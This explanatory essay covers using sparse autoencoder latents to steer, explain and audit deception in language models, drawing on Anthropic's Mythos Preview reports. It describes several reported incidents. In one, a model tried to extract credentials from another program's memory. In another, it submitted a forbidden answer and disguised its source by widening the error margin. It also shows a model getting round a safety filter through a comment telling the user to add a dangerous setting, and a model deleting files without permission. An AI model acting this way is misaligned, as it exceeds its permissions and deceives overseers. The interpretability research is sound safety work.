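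In April 2026, Anthropic published steering results for early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another running program's memory. An SAE latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so.

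Turning this latent down made the model less likely to search for credentials, and it continued the task by ordinary means. Turning the latent up strongly also reduced the searching, but by making the model stop and refuse. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger one made it less common. An auditor might therefore conclude that the latent prevents bad behaviour after trying only a strong increase, or that it causes bad behaviour after trying only a decrease.

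Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so the idea of the action becomes more prominent at low strength and the disapproval dominates at high strength. As evidence, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with the directions for various emotions. The ten closest were all unpleasant, agitated emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top.

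However, the latent's cosine similarity with those three was only 0.13, so it is nearly independent of them by the geometric standard. If the explanation is right, a small overlap, or something the angle doesn't capture, was enough to change what the model did. Changing one feature may therefore still affect others, even when their directions are almost at right angles.

Steering with emotion directions also had side effects. Adding a "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect. Anthropic found these directions by comparing activations on different stories, without an SAE, so such side effects aren't limited to SAE latents.

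It can also be hard to tell whether a change in behaviour reveals something about the model or is a side effect of the intervention. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to the model's awareness that it was being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while its tendency to deceive changed little. This result is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test, but also with the suppression having removed some general caution that the same directions carry.

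Steering has also performed worse than simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which a judge model scored answers on whether they included a requested concept, stayed fluent and still addressed the user's question. The last two scores check for side effects. Asking for the concept in the prompt and training the model further on examples both did better than turning up an SAE latent. Prompting is less useful against deception, though, because a deceptive model might ignore an instruction to be honest.

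### Explaining one deceptive answer

Suppose that the model tells a customer a flattering lie, and the company wants to know why. At the model's last layer, an SAE can divide up the odds of the lie exactly. Let d be the output vector for the first token of the lie minus the output vector for the first token of the truth. The log-odds between the two are then

h · d = b · d + u₁(v₁ · d) + u₂(v₂ · d) + … + e · d

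where e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each latent's term is its contribution to the lie. At earlier layers, researchers have to estimate the contributions, for example from how much a small change in each latent would alter the output.

Different dictionaries can divide the same total differently among their latents. Let p be the direction for lying and c the direction added when a lie is flattering, so that a flattering lie produces p + c, and suppose that p · d = 2 and c · d = 1. If p and c have separate latents, the lying latent contributes 2 to the log-odds and the flattery latent contributes 1. In an absorbed dictionary, the general lying latent is off, and a latent for "flattering lie" contributes all 3. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but an auditor who looked up the lying latent would find that it contributed 2 of the 3 in the first dictionary and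 nothing in the second.

This use requires a reason to prefer one dictionary over another, even though it doesn't require the latents to be independent. Training doesn't reliably provide that reason, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their latents.

The model can also change while the dictionary stays fixed. Anthropic wanted to know why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common in Mythos Preview during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The same latent often had different effects on behaviour at different points in training, so Anthropic couldn't attribute the change simply to some latent becoming more active. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands was more informative.

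Explanations of single answers also don't easily add up to an account of the whole model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, think the main obstacle is that two features can appear connected when their directions overlap, even if the connection has no real function. Mainly to avoid this problem, their group turned to attribution graphs, which trace how features led to one particular output. But the company can't predict from a graph of one lie when the model will lie again.

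### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs work much better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Detection and steering require choosing a concept first. A researcher who doesn't know which concept matters can instead search an SAE's dictionary for latents that predict an outcome.

One study used SAE latents in this way to find what makes people click on news headlines, and its hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from simpler methods. Another looked for latents that predict which chatbot answers human raters prefer, and found that the raters often favoured toxic answers. In a third, a model wrote the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A "rabbit" latent was active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the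 rhyme.

A dictionary doesn't have to be complete or independent to suggest concepts worth testing. It doesn't need high recall either, because researchers can then label the texts directly and test the concept without the latent. If the latent missed half the cases or had the wrong label, the test should reveal it. Precision matters more, since a latent that fired on all animals could not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

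The two groups that found SAE probes disappointing had some success with this kind of use. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. Only their harmless data contained questions, so they changed the formatting. Otherwise, the linear probe might also have relied on question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and three language models voting together judged 25% of the labels in a sample to be wrong. SAEs made these errors easier to find, but Kantamneni and colleagues could also find them with ordinary logistic regression.

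Audits of new models can use features in a similar way. Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training transcripts for incidents it didn't already know about, using SAE latents for concepts that were mostly known in advance, such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and distress. It sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's value was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying cases.

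Anthropic separately investigated an episode in which an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Latents for cheating fired once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired as the model chose the margin of error. The model had written down some of its reasoning, so anyone reading the transcript could have seen the cover-up. The latents added evidence about when the accident turned into concealment.

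Another episode shows that a latent's label is not enough to judge a model's intent. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so it left a comment telling the user to add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and evasion fired, although the comment mentioned neither. But a second tool, a model that describes activations in words, suggested that Mythos Preview regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

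Later audits have also used evidence from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 gave an AI investigator interpretability tools to review transcripts, and a judge scored the investigator's findings. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The missing estimate matters for deception because a model might be honest only when it thinks someone is testing it.

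### Working with latents that depend on one another

Someone who gives up on independent atoms can still choose a dictionary that suits the kind of deception check they want to run. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that the number of latents is a "knob" for setting how finely we view a model. A small dictionary with one broad latent for lying might suit a first check, while a larger one with many narrow latents would be better for finding an unexpected kind of lie. But dictionary size may not be the most important setting for detection. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made little difference to their probes, which did better when more latents were active at once.

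Another option is to treat a group of latents as one unit, as researchers have done with latents for the days of the week. This would make the earlier explanation of the flattering lie more stable, because the latents for lying and flattery together contribute 3 in either dictionary.

For detection, the company could flag a conversation whenever any latent in a "deception" group fires. This improves recall but also increases false alarms. If each of ten latents wrongly fires in 1% of honest conversations, and their errors are independent, the group will flag almost 10% of honest conversations.

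The company can also write down which features imply or exclude others, as Carnap did with meaning postulates. Anthropic removed fiction from the flagged transcripts, which works like a rule of exclusion that says writing a villain's lies doesn't count as lying.

Recording an implication can reverse the conclusion of an audit. Suppose that the company compares two versions of its model on 1,000 conversations each, using a dictionary in which a "flattering lie" latent has absorbed part of the general "deception" latent, so that the two never fire together:

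| Conversations in which the latent fires | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | 40 | 10 |
| "Flattering lie" | 6 | 60 |
| Either one | 46 | 70 |

If the company counts only the "deception" latent, deception seems to have fallen by three quarters. But if it records that every flattering lie is a deception, it has to count the latent for flattering lies too, and deception has risen by about half.

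The company could test for this implication by comparing the latents' directions, or by turning off the "flattering lie" latent and seeing whether the model stops lying. Checking which latents fire together wouldn't reveal it. The company would also have to check that the "flattering lie" label is accurate. If half of that latent's firings were on sincere compliments, the totals would be 43 and 40, and the newer version would look slightly more honest after all.
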